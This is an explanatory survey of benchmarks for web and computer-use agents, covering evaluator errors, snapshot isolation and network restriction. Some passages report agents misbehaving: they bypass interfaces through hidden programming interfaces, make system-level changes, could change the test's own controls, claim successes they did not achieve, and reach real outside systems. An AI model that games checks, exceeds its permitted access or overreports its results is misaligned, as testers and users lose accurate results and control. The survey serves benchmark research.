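Miyai and colleagues estimate that a perfect agent would score around 80% on WebArena's 684 tasks that don't involve the map. They reviewed the 229 of these tasks that three agents had all failed, and found mistakes in the task or its reference answer in 75 cases and problems with the evaluator in 59. These 134 faulty tasks are about 20% of the 684. The true number is probably higher, because they did not review tasks that at least one agent had passed.

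Some errors raise scores instead. A "must include" check can pass an agent that lists ten customers when only one is correct. *Surfer 2* counts 176 tasks with this check and only 45 that require an exact match. Reviewers who check only failed runs will miss these errors. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), for example, people reviewed every failed run on the 165-task version and changed the result when the site's data or the screenshots proved the agent had succeeded. These corrections make the scores fairer to the agents but can only raise them.

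*WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Bredeson and colleagues, 2025) went further by auditing all 812 tasks while keeping the original sites. The team clarified ambiguous instructions, repaired evaluators that did not fit their tasks and replaced text matching with comparisons that recognize data types such as dates and prices. These changes reduced false negatives, meaning successful runs scored as failures, by about 11% for the baseline agent. The team measured this with only one agent, so the effect on others is hard to predict.

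The agent now has to return its answer in a fixed format, which ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* illustrates with a question about monthly orders. The agent states whether it retrieved data, changed data or only navigated, and whether it succeeded or why it could not. It also lists any data it found. The evaluator converts "Jan" and "January" to the same value before comparing them. The new format also lets the evaluator reject an agent that opens the right page but never reports the figures on it. The original evaluator accepted such agents in some retrieval tasks.

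To check navigation and changes, the released software uses a log of the browser's requests and the status of the server's responses. Testers can therefore rescore an old run without starting the sites, for instance after someone corrects a task. But the evaluator infers the final state from the log instead of reading it from the database, so it can mark a successful run as failed because of an unexpected request.

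El Hattami and colleagues also selected a hard subset of 137 tasks that reduces the cost of a test by 83%. The version ServiceNow now distributes has 258 hard tasks, so two scores on "WebArena-Verified Hard" may come from different sets of tasks.

### WebChoreArena and the scores in 2026

WebChoreArena's tasks require an agent to collect and remember a lot of information, such as the number of comments on each of the top 40 posts in a forum, and often to calculate with it. Miyai and colleagues used four of WebArena's sites because product lists and review counts on live sites change too often for such tasks to have a fixed answer. They agree, however, that benchmarks should test ordinary navigation on real websites. They also wrote stricter instructions about answer format to avoid the errors they had found in WebArena.

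WebChoreArena separates models more clearly than the original WebArena. With the same agent program, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 23.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.8% and GPT-5 48.3%, while their WebArena scores were close together. Eight students who did one task per template scored 50.2%, and most of their mistakes came from overlooking instructions or miscounting. A person's score on these tasks reflects patience as much as skill, so an agent that scores above 50% is not necessarily better than people at using websites.

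On the original benchmark, the best GPT-4 agent scored 14.41% in 2023, compared with 78.24% for five computer science students. In Steel.dev's ranking, with entries checked in October 2026, WebTactix is first with 74.3%, ahead of OpAgent with 71.6% and ColorBrowserAgent with 71.2%. WebTactix's developers left out 13 of the 812 tasks, and if these are included, its 594 successes come to 73.2%.

These gaps are too small to rank the systems. If all 812 tasks were independent, a score near 72% would have a 95% margin of error of about three points. But tasks from the same template are similar, and if an agent always passed or failed a template as a whole, the margin would be nearly six points. The leading scores are also close to the ceiling of about 80% that Miyai and colleagues estimated. The three systems run on DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, all models from 2025, so their scores are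 poor evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

Scores on WebArena-Verified, the corrected edition, are lower so far. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested single models on it as a baseline for a method that switches between a cheap model and an expensive one. GPT-5.2 scored 60.1% and GPT-5 mini 55.0%. The systems at the top of Steel.dev's ranking use more elaborate agent programs, so the difference doesn't show that the corrected tasks are harder.

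Running all 812 tasks cost roughly $272 with GPT-5.2, or about 34 cents per task, and about $43 with GPT-5 mini. The evaluators are ordinary programs and add almost nothing to the cost, unlike the paid human evaluation for Online-Mind2Web.

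## OSWorld: whole computers restored from snapshots

WebArena's tasks take place in a browser, but office work often moves between programs. Someone might download a spreadsheet, edit it and attach it to an email. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on such work by giving them a whole computer. It runs Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird email program, the LibreOffice office suite and other ordinary software.

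In OSWorld, the agent uses a virtual machine, a program on a real computer (the host) that imitates a second computer with its own operating system. Before each task, the testing software restores a snapshot, a saved copy of the virtual machine's complete state. The agent can delete files or change settings in the virtual machine without harming the host.

### From set-up to verdict

Each task's configuration file controls four stages. During set-up, the testing software restores the snapshot, copies in any files the task needs and opens the right programs. During interaction, the agent receives a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both, and responds with short Python commands, such as one that clicks at given coordinates. During post-processing, the software prepares the result for checking, for example by saving an open file. During evaluation, it fetches the relevant data from the machine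 and passes them to a scoring function.

One task, based on a question from Stack Overflow, asks the agent to use tab stops to align part of each sentence in a document to the left and the rest to the right. The set-up stage downloads a Word file about e-book purchases to the desktop and opens it in LibreOffice Writer. When the agent reports that it has finished, the software brings the document's window to the front and saves the file, so an agent that made the right changes but forgot to save them can still pass. The evaluator then fetches the saved file and checks it. For most office tasks, it compares the file with a correct version or reads certain properties from it, so the agent's choice of menus or shortcuts does not matter.

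Other evaluators read a program's settings. If the task is to make VLC the default video player, the evaluator only checks which player Ubuntu now uses. For tasks about writing an email, the evaluator inspects the draft in the composing window, so the agent never has to send anything.

Separate snapshots for every task would take up gigabytes each, so OSWorld starts from shared snapshots and runs set-up commands to produce 302 different starting states. Each starting state therefore depends on all its set-up commands working. In one task, the agent has to copy a picture to the cursor's position in a document. The set-up presses the down key eight times to move the cursor to the ninth line. If Writer is still loading, the cursor ends up somewhere else, and the agent starts from a state that the evaluator wasn't written for.

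OSWorld has 369 tasks, of which 268 involve a single program and 101 involve several. Thirty of the 369 are deliberately impossible. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours on the tasks, or almost five hours per task, including about one hour on set-up and two on the evaluator. WebChoreArena's tasks took far less work, but its team could reuse existing sites and accounts. However, adding a new program to OSWorld often just means installing it.

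The agent uses the real programs, so visual and functional fidelity to that software is close to perfect. But most people use Windows and Microsoft Office, which OSWorld largely avoids for licensing reasons. Xie and colleagues adapted 43 tasks to Windows and report a correlation of 0.7 between an agent's results on the original and Windows versions. The agent succeeded on only 2.55% of the Windows tasks, or about one of the 43, so the correlation is very weak evidence that scores on the original tasks predict scores on Windows.

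The tidy starting screens may also make the tasks easier. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which a GPT-4V agent did fairly well and moved or shrank the windows, or covered the screen with unrelated programs. The agent's success rate fell by more than 60%. Newer models may cope better with clutter.

### What restoring a snapshot isolates

Restoring the snapshot removes any files or programs the agent added, brings back files it deleted and resets settings. It also clears the browser's cookies and stops anything still running, including unfinished local writes. This is as thorough as replacing a WebArena container, and it covers the browser too.

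Each agent has its own machine, so changes one run makes inside its machine don't affect parallel runs. This takes more computing power because every run needs a full operating system. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), a report by the University of Hong Kong group behind OSWorld, describes running up to 50 machines at once on Amazon's cloud, which shortened a full test from more than ten hours to minutes.

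Restoring a snapshot can't undo anything outside the machine. Emails the agent sent, files it uploaded and changes it made to online accounts remain after the reset, as do websites' records of the machine's IP address.

Teams using separate machines could still interfere with each other's tests because they downloaded files from the same place. XLANG Lab originally kept OSWorld's set-up files, and the correct versions used for scoring, on Google Drive. When too many people downloaded them, Google temporarily blocked downloads for everyone, which disrupted evaluations. XLANG Lab has since moved the files to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

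Resetting the machine also erases evidence of any harm the agent caused. OSWorld's original evaluators mostly check whether the agent produced the requested result, so an agent that edits the right spreadsheet but also deletes an unrelated folder can receive a full score. Xie and colleagues found no efficient way to detect side effects.

### Which tasks use live sites and real accounts

OSWorld's machines are connected to the internet. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the benchmark after its July 2025 update, estimates that about 10% of the 361 tasks it examined rely on live data. One task is to find the cheapest New York hotel on TripAdvisor for two adults next weekend. Its evaluator looks for elements at exact positions in the page's HTML, so a redesign of the site could make the task impossible to pass.

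Some evaluators fetch the current reference answer themselves. If a task asks for the number of citations to a researcher's work, for example, the evaluator can look it up when the agent finishes. This keeps the answer up to date, but the evaluator then fails if the site changes or blocks it.

The live-site tasks that Epoch AI and XLANG Lab describe are mostly searches for things like hotels, rental cars and available dates. The evaluators check the page or its URL, so an agent can pass without making a booking. But as with WebVoyager, write safety depends on the agent doing no more than the task requires.

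Eight further tasks use a real Google account. OSWorld's *Google Account Guideline* tells each tester to register a blank account and put its email address and password in a settings file, which the set-up stage uses to log in. It warns that people using the same account at the same time would interfere with each other's resets and evaluations. It also advises against using an existing account because the tests could mess up the owner's files. These tasks evidently change data on Google's servers, and restoring the virtual machine doesn't undo those changes, though using a blank account limits the damage.

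The eight OSWorld tasks that use Google Drive often fail before they begin, because Google may demand a phone code or refuse the login when the account appears on a new device or IP address, as often happens with cloud machines. Testers can therefore report results on either all 369 tasks or the 361 that don't use Google Drive, and are asked to say which they used. If all eight fail at login and count as failures, an agent that solves 80% of the other tasks scores about 78% overall.

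The version of *OSWorld* in Inspect Evals, a library maintained with the UK AI Security Institute, by default leaves out tasks that need network access. This avoids blocked logins and changing pages, but the agent doesn't have to deal with the open web.

### The OSWorld-Verified repairs

OSWorld's developers spent more than 400 hours checking its tasks before releasing it in 2024, but it still needed extensive repairs. About ten people spent two months working through more than 300 issues reported by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. XLANG Lab released the repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025.

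Some problems came from websites changing or detecting bots, as on WebVoyager. Speedtest.net had removed a download option that one task required, Budget.com had introduced a CAPTCHA, and NBA.com restricted access by location. The team rewrote evaluators to check a page's address instead of its HTML, sent traffic through proxies, and replaced some sites with similar ones, such as SeatGeek with Ticketek. They also added a field to the task files to mark tasks likely to break again.

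These repairs help only until the sites change again, so XLANG Lab began building simulated pages for the affected tasks. It also concluded that reliable scoring takes more human work than it had expected.

Other problems had nothing to do with the web. An instruction to join two CSV files didn't say what to do with the second header row, so the team now accepts every reasonable version. The team had also marked a task to change the background in the VS Code editor as impossible, but agents could do it by installing an extension, and any agent that did so would have failed.

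XLANG Lab reports that it mainly changed evaluators and edited instructions only when necessary. Epoch AI found that the July release had updated most of the instructions, and that about 10% had changed again since then. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but both imply that scores from before and after the update aren't comparable. Later edits cause the same problem on a smaller scale, because an agent's score can rise when someone fixes a previously impossible task.

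### How much of OSWorld requires a graphical interface

Epoch AI also examined what the tasks measure. One of its researchers classified every task, and a second checked a random sample. About 15% of the tasks need only text commands typed in a terminal. In another 30%, the agent can replace much of the intended clicking with Python scripts. For example, in one task the agent must fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in LibreOffice, but an agent can change the file directly with a few lines of code.

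An agent can usually pass OSWorld's tasks by running code instead of using the interface, because the evaluators check only the final state. Agents with tools for running code score considerably higher than those limited to the interface, and Epoch AI observed Claude Sonnet 4 installing spreadsheet packages even when its testers had given it no such tool. Using code is a sensible way to do office work, but it means that a higher OSWorld score may come from better programming and be weak evidence of whether the agent can use a website or program that it can't control with code.

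Most tasks are also short. Epoch AI cites an analysis by Abhyankar and colleagues, which found that most can be completed with fewer than ten clicks, text entries and key commands, and only 5% need more than 50. Epoch AI judges that about 10% of tasks have serious errors, such as a wrong reference answer, and that many others have ambiguous instructions. One task asks the agent to "align the first textbox" on several slides, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, so an agent that can do both may still fail by choosing the wrong one.

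### OSWorld 2.0

By 2026 the best agents had nearly reached the top of the original benchmark. The best model in Xie and colleagues' first test solved 12.24% of the tasks. A year later, XLANG Lab reported 60.76% for the agent CoACT-1 on OSWorld-Verified. Qwen3.8-Max leads Steel.dev's ranking, updated on 30 September 2026, with 86.1%. People scored 72.36% in the original study, but they were students new to the software, and they worked on the tasks before the repairs. If about 10% of tasks still contain serious errors, the benchmark has little room left to separate the strongest agents.

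*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaced the short tasks with 108 longer ones. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes for the original tasks. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the reimbursement rules, match receipts in an email account to bank charges, find an employee number in an older claim, react to an email that arrives while it is working, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting.

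Yuan and colleagues host 31 websites themselves so that tasks don't require real bank and email accounts. MailHub replaces Gmail, VaultBank replaces Chase's online banking, and TravelHub replaces Booking.com. A few sites, such as GitLab, run the original software. Before a task, the testing software loads the accounts, messages and transactions as structured data. Afterwards, the evaluator reads the final data and any uploaded files.

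The bank payments and visa applications in these tasks therefore change only the testers' own data. The testers can also send the agent a new message partway through a task, and ten of the tasks require this. Functional fidelity is harder to guarantee than for LibreOffice, because the replicas contain only the rules and error messages that the team programmed.

Several agents can use one of these sites at once without seeing each other's changes. Each browser has a cookie with its own user ID, and the site keeps separate data and files for each ID. This needs far fewer resources than WebArena's separate containers, but isolation depends on the site always using the right ID.

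The evaluator tests an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed, weighted by importance, while full completion requires passing all of them. Ordinary programs decide most of the score, and a language model decides 11.53%, judging things such as whether an email suits its context. On states from 20 tasks, the model agreed with people on 98.5% of the checkpoints it judged.

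The table gives some of the June 2026 results, from runs limited to 500 steps. The first three models could perform several actions per step, and the others could perform only one.

| Model | Fully completed | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
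| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 |

Requiring an agent to pass every checkpoint is a strict standard. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would complete only about a quarter of its tasks. Despite the low completion rates, agents may therefore have made progress on the tasks they didn't complete. But an expense claim with one wrong amount may be useless to the person who asked for it, so the partial score can make an agent look more useful than it is.

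Developers have released stronger models since June, so the table doesn't show the limit of what agents can do in late 2026. It also shows how expensive such tests have become. Running all 108 tasks with Claude Opus 4.8 costs about $7,800, almost 30 times as much as testing GPT-5.2 on all of WebArena-Verified.

To keep scores comparable, Yuan and colleagues publish fixed releases that specify the exact tasks, website code and machine images, and they put any correction in a new release. This addresses Epoch AI's complaint about the original benchmark, but testers can still change other parts of the test. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, used the June release but let its agent run shell commands as well as click. It also used Qwen3.7-Plus as the agent, the judge and the simulated user who answers the agent's questions. Yuan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and simulated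 user, so a difference in scores may partly come from the judge.

The new benchmark also includes eight checks for side effects that the original evaluators missed, such as damaged documents, a full disk or a leaked password. In one task, an agent uploaded a project to the test GitLab site without noticing that it contained a secret access key. The key was fake and the site was local, but the same mistake with a real key on a public site could have given strangers access to the owner's account.

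Yuan and colleagues reviewed 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the agents still bypassed the visible interface in about a third of them, for example by forcing programs to close or using a site's hidden programming interface. On a replica, such shortcuts can give agents access to the test's own controls. The software behind most of the OSWorld 2.0 sites includes functions for reading, editing and resetting their data, and an agent that could reach them might complete a task without using the site properly. The team checked the tasks for such loopholes before release but acknowledges that agents may learn to exploit the replicas over time.

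### Enforcing the boundary at the network

Yuan and colleagues renamed the replicas partly so that an agent that closes a tab won't go to the real Gmail by mistake. This reduces accidents, but the agent still has full access to the open web for searching and browsing, so it can write to real services even though the local sites make that unnecessary.

A virtual machine doesn't prevent such writes either, because its network connection can still reach any public site. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet.

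As with WebArena, testers need to restrict network access, in this case to the local sites and approved outside addresses. They should do this from outside the virtual machine, because an agent may be able to change a firewall inside it. Claude Opus 4.7 made system-level changes in 35 of its 108 runs on OSWorld 2.0. Testers also need to check the approved addresses, since a site useful for research may accept posts or uploads.

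Blocking the open web breaks benchmark tasks that involve looking something up or installing a program from the internet, unless the testers provide local copies of what the agent needs.

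## REAL and TimeWarp: purpose-built sites whose behaviour can be varied

OSWorld 2.0 uses purpose-built bank and email sites so that agents don't need real accounts. Testers who control a site's code can also change how it looks, how slowly it loads or when it fails, one at a time. Several benchmarks use this control to measure how agents handle errors, pop-ups and redesigns.

### REAL's copies of 11 commercial sites

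*REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) has 112 tasks on copies of 11 widely used sites. The copied sites are Amazon (called Omnizon), Airbnb (called Staynb), Gmail, Google Calendar, DoorDash, Uber, LinkedIn, United Airlines, OpenTable, Upwork and Zillow.

The sites are deterministic, as WebArena's are. Garg and colleagues fixed all the data that would normally vary, such as prices, availability and messages, and locked the date and time zone. If a window seat on a flight is available in one run, it is available at the same price in every run.

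A deterministic site doesn't make the whole test repeatable. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), which presents a benchmark of 1,800 tasks on ten fixed sites, points out that the model may still act differently each time, because its output is partly random and its provider's service can vary. But when two runs on a fixed site differ, the tester knows that the site didn't cause the difference.

REAL keeps the user's data in localStorage, a small store that the browser maintains for each site. Its contents survive a page refresh and are available in every tab. The testing program starts a separate browser for each task, so runs don't share data, even in parallel. WebArena needs a separate container for each run to get the same isolation. In REAL, opening the address "/clear" restores the defaults.

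Write safety is also strong, because an order or booking changes only the data in the agent's own browser. REAL's developers host the sites publicly, so testers have nothing to install but depend on the developers to keep the sites online and unchanged. The browser needs an internet connection, so testers have to restrict its network access, as with OSWorld.

### Scoring a booking by what changed

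In one Staynb task, the agent must find the last place the user stayed in London that has at least 4.5 stars, book it for 12 to 14 December, and send the landlord a message mentioning the earlier stay.

The testing program first opens a configuration address that prepares the site. The agent then has to find the earlier stay, open the listing, choose the dates, confirm the booking and write the message. The site saves each change in localStorage. When the agent declares it has finished, the program compares the initial and final contents of localStorage. The difference should include a new booking and a new message.

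For tasks that change data, the evaluator checks this difference against a list of expected values and gives the point only if every value matches exactly. An agent that booked the right flat for the wrong dates, 13 to 15 December, fails if the list includes the dates. Garg and colleagues describe a similar mistake on Omnizon, where an agent had to buy two items but clicked the wrong button for the second. It checked out with one item in the cart and treated the task as complete. The stored data shows that the second item is missing, although the agent did not detect this.

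For questions, a language model judges the agent's answer against a written rubric. Tasks that combine a question with a change require both checks to pass.

The difference lists every stored change, so testers could also use it to find side effects. But an evaluator that checks only the expected values can miss an unwanted second booking. Exact matching may also reject a reasonable solution that the task writer didn't foresee. Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) reused REAL's tasks in *WAREX* to study how agents handle web failures. They chose REAL's language-model evaluator because they considered it more accurate than the localStorage check.

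Because REAL keeps its data in the browser and lets agents run their own JavaScript in the page, an agent could in principle write a booking straight into localStorage without using the site's interface. Testers who want to measure how well an agent uses the interface should restrict it to clicking, typing and scrolling.

### How closely REAL matches the sites it copies

REAL's sites look much more like the ones people use than WebArena's do, and the agent's changes last for the rest of the run. For example, a product added to the cart is still there after the agent opens another page.

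The functions are less complete. Each site includes only those its builders wrote, whereas WebArena runs the real GitLab program. The agent starts already logged in and never encounters a CAPTCHA, and no other customers can take the last room while it compares prices.

Testers can add some of these difficulties themselves through settings in the configuration URL, which can slow down the site, hide the labels that screen readers use, make the search for an Uber driver fail or change the price of a ride. As in WebArena, some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as booking a flight that doesn't exist.

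Garg and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with their basic agent program, solving 41.07% of the tasks, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 38.39%. GPT-4o solved 14.29%. Anthropic's own computer-use agent solved 42.90%, only two tasks more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the basic program. With 112 tasks, a score near 41% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the ranking at the top is uncertain. People solved 96.42% with a limit of three minutes per task.

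OpenAI's computer-using agent completed only eight tasks (7.14%) on REAL, although Operator, which is built on the same technology, completed 61.3% of Online-Mind2Web. A gap this large is probably due more to how the testers connected the agent to REAL than to its ability to use websites. All these scores are for agents from early 2025 and are weak evidence of how agents perform in late 2026.

### TimeWarp: the same content in six designs

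On a live site, testers would have to wait years to see how an agent copes with redesigns, and the content would change in the meantime. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) provides three purpose-built sites, each in six designs. Wiki contains articles from Simple English Wikipedia, News presents Wikinews articles in the style of the BBC's site, and Shop lists about 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. Designs 1 to 5 follow the history of the web from about 2000 to the present, and design 6 is a plain, modern-looking baseline.

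All six designs of a site use the same server program and data. In the 2001 version of Wiki, the search box is at the bottom of the page and long articles have no table of contents. In the latest historical versions of News and Shop, the agent has to click an icon on News before the search box appears, and Shop shows pop-up advertisements. Ishmam and Marino modelled the designs on archived pages but didn't test on the Wayback Machine, partly because it returns errors for pages that nobody archived.

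The 231 goals make 1,386 tasks across the six designs. Most ask for information, and fixed rules check the answers to 229 of them. Some ask the agent to buy something and report the shop's confirmation code, which is calculated from the product and the chosen option. An agent that buys the wrong size gets a different code, so the evaluator doesn't need to inspect the shop's database.

The researchers set aside 768 tasks for training, which leaves 103 goals for testing on each design. The table gives success rates for two small open models, averaged over three runs. Qwen-3 VL 8B received either the page's HTML or a screenshot with numbered labels on the elements it could use. Qwen-3 4B received the accessibility tree and was tested both without extra training and after training only on design 1.

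| Design | Qwen-3 VL 8B, labelled screenshot | Qwen-3 VL 8B, HTML | Qwen-3 4B, untrained | Qwen-3 4B, trained on design 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 2.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% | 23.0% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 23.3% | 18.4% | 19.1% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 22.6% | 19.4% | 16.5% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 24.6% | 20.7% | 15.2% |
| 5 (newest) | 14.2% | 20.4% | 18.8% | 9.7% |
| 6 (plain baseline) | 21.0% | 27.2% | 23.0% | 12.9% |

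With labelled screenshots, the same model solved eight times as many tasks on design 4 as on design 1. With HTML, its success rate varied much less across designs, and part of that variation could be chance. This suggests that the designs differed more in appearance than in underlying code, at least in ways that affected this model.

Training on one design barely helped on that design and hurt on the later ones. On design 5, the trained model scored about half as high as the untrained one. When Ishmam and Marino trained the same model on designs 1 to 5, it scored 29.7% on the unseen design 6, compared with 23.0% without training. An agent trained in any fixed test environment can likewise learn habits specific to one layout and lose more general skills.

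People solved 97.1% of the tasks on every design, which Ishmam and Marino take as evidence that the designs don't make the tasks harder. The method partly guaranteed this result. Participants first tried each task on one randomly chosen design, then repeated on all six only the tasks they had failed or that seemed difficult. The study therefore assumed that someone who easily solved a task on one design could solve it on the others. That is plausible, but it would hide small differences between designs, and people who repeat a task benefit from practice.

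The "flip rate" is weaker evidence that design matters than the differences in average success. It is the share of goals that an agent solves on at least one design and fails on at least one other, and Ishmam and Marino attribute such failures to the design. The untrained Qwen-3 4B had a flip rate of 75.3% and an average success rate of 20.4%. But an agent that succeeded at random 20.4% of the time would also have a flip rate of about 75% with one attempt on each of the six designs (1 − 0.204⁶ − 0.796⁶).

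TimeWarp did not run the same test on any frontier model. GPT-5, which produced the training examples, succeeded on 757 of 768 tasks across all six designs, but it used plans that people had corrected. In a small trial without those corrections, it succeeded on 60–70% of tasks. Stronger models may therefore be less sensitive to old designs than the small ones in the table, but TimeWarp's results don't establish this.

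Adding a design requires only one new front end, but adding a site requires six, so each new site takes about six times as much work to build as an ordinary test site.

### StressWeb: controlled disturbances

TimeWarp changes a whole design at once, whereas *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one kind of disturbance at a time. It has 149 tasks on ten sites, including a shop, a calendar, an email service and a file store. AI agents wrote the sites to fit the tasks, and people checked and corrected them.

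Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted every task on the clean site and under six disturbances. They had access to screenshots and the page's HTML, and could take up to 100 steps. Scores are the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly, so, like OSWorld 2.0's partial scores, they aren't comparable with success rates.

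| Setting | What changes | Average checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 54% |
| Noisy code | Hidden, decoy and fragmented elements in the page's HTML | 50% |
| Distorted layout | Text sizes, rotated elements and shifted positions | 46% |
| Failed actions | Clicks and text entries fail at random, with a probability of 35% | 46% |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the agent and need a response | 43% |
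| Double-click, with instructions | Some buttons need a double-click, and the page explains this | 31% |
| Double-click, without instructions | The first click only selects the button | 26% |

Every model did worse under every disturbance, while people passed all the checkpoints in all seven settings, usually in seven to ten steps. The models also became worse at recognising failure, and in the most extreme case claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved. With double-click buttons, agents took the same action at least twice in a row in about 96% of runs, and one agent repeated an action 92 times.

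Requiring a double-click to follow a link or submit a form causes the largest drops, but it is also the least realistic change, since few websites do this. A failure rate of 35% is also far higher than most users would tolerate, although Bai and colleagues call it moderate. These settings are useful for testing whether an agent notices that an action had no effect. The 11-point drop with pop-ups is more relevant to ordinary browsing.

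Testers can introduce some disturbances without owning the site. Kara and colleagues place a proxy, a program that passes on web traffic, between the agent and the site. The proxy can delay a page for ten seconds, replace it with a server error or hold back the JavaScript that makes its buttons work. It works with REAL, WebArena and the live sites of WebVoyager, and agents' success rates fell significantly on all three. In most of these cases, a person would refresh the page. The rest of a live site can still change during testing, however, so the proxy gives the cleanest comparison on a fixed site.

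### WebForge: pop-ups and delays as standard

StressWeb starts from a clean site, whereas *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) makes pop-up advertisements, cookie-consent dialogs and network delays a normal part of its test sites. A series of AI agents plans each task, builds a site for it, adds the disturbances and then follows the known solution in a browser to check that it works. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed.

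In one task, the agent has to book a garden wedding in May 2026. It must find the affordable dates on a colour-coded price calendar, compare them with a chart of when the white roses bloom, and choose a Saturday if possible. Only 16 May meets all the conditions. The venue costs $3,200 and catering for 80 guests costs $7,200, and a 10% service fee brings the total to $11,440. The agent reports this total and the confirmation code.

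The sites consist entirely of files that the browser can open without a server, and keep bookings and carts in localStorage. Copies are therefore easy to isolate, and a booking can't reach a real business. For many tasks, the site calculates a code from everything the agent has done and shows a misleading code if something is wrong. An agent that skips a step can't tell from the code alone that it has failed.

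Peng Yuan and colleagues tested 14 model configurations. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 69.9% and GPT-5.2 59.5%. On the hardest third of the benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro scored 58.0%. Without screenshots, its overall score fell to 59.2%. They tested every model with the pop-ups and delays present, so the scores don't measure how many failures these caused.

Every configuration failed on 107 of the tasks, including 15 at the easiest level. Some of these may be very hard, but others may have unclear instructions, which an agent that already has the solution could easily overlook. Automatic generation makes it easy to add tasks, but it also means that no person checks them for such faults.

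As evidence that WebForge's results carry over to real sites, Peng Yuan and colleagues note that another benchmark ranks Gemini 3 Pro first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 second and GPT-5 third. This evidence is weak, because three models can easily fall into the same order by chance, and WebForge tested GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.

### Does a clean site overstate reliability?

StressWeb, WAREX and WebForge all argue that agents should be tested on pages that load slowly, fail or interrupt the user, as real pages do. An agent that never meets an error has not shown that it can recover from one. StressWeb gives the clearest support because it tested the same models on the same tasks with and without each disturbance.

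A clean site may be good enough for comparing agents. In StressWeb, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first three places on the clean sites and kept those places when pop-ups appeared. GPT-5.2 fell from 55.5% to 39.8%, and from fourth place to sixth. A developer choosing between the leading models would have learned much the same from either test, but one deciding whether to let GPT-5.2 work unsupervised would need the results with pop-ups.

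Disturbances occur naturally on live sites, but several things change at once, so testers can't tell whether a redesign, more bot checks or slower servers caused a drop in an agent's score. TimeWarp keeps the tasks and data the same, so a large difference in an agent's score between two designs must come from the design. REAL's settings and the WAREX proxy allow similar comparisons for errors. For example, the proxy can make a particular page fail on its first visit, so that every agent that opens the page meets the same fault.

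Testers who vary a site in a controlled way still need to repeat their runs, because the agent's own randomness can look like an effect of the site, as the flip rate shows. They also need to know how often each disturbance occurs on real sites before they can say how much a clean test overstates reliability. If pop-ups like StressWeb's appeared in one run in ten, the models would pass about 53% of the checkpoints on average (0.9 × 54% + 0.1 × 43%), one point less than on the clean sites. The gap would be 11 points if the pop-ups appeared in every run.

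## World of Bits and Mind2Web: the first recordings of real sites

REAL and TimeWarp required their developers to program every page an agent could open. Recording a real site avoids that work because the pages already exist. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) recorded the traffic of real sites and replayed it to a browser that an agent controlled, so the agent could use the sites. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) saved the pages from people's visits to 137 sites and tested whether an agent could predict each person's next action, without letting the agent use the sites.

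### Three sets of tasks in World of Bits

Shi and colleagues wanted to train agents to use websites with basic mouse and keyboard actions. They relied partly on reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task many times and learns from its score on each attempt. This method needs a site that stays the same throughout training and a clear scoring rule, and live sites provide neither.

World of Bits has three sets of tasks, and only the second and third use recordings:

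- MiniWoB consists of small pages that the researchers wrote by hand, each testing a simple skill such as pressing a particular button.
- FormWoB has four flight-booking tasks, in which the agent enters the details of a trip on a recorded site.
- QAWoB consists of questions written by crowdworkers, who also demonstrated how to find the answers on real websites.

The hand-made pages are much simpler than real ones. Deng and colleagues count an average of 28 elements per page and 3.6 actions per task in MiniWoB++, a later extension of the first set. Their own recordings of real sites average 1,135 elements per page and 7.3 actions per task.

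### Replaying a site's traffic

While a person demonstrates a task, a proxy between the browser and the site stores each request and response. When an agent later attempts the task, the proxy returns the stored responses.

Shi and colleagues call the result an offline approximation of the site. An agent that learns by trial and error will soon click on something that nobody clicked during the demonstrations. If the click triggers a request that isn't in the cache, a proxy can return an error or substitute a similar response. Newer systems avoid some of these cache misses. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), for example, ignores timestamps when it matches requests.

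Flight-booking forms suit this method well. Most of the work happens on one page, and submitting the form produces a request that contains the airports and dates. An evaluator can compare these values with the instructions without a server to search for flights. Question-answering tasks are harder to support because the recording must include every page the agent needs to reach the answer.

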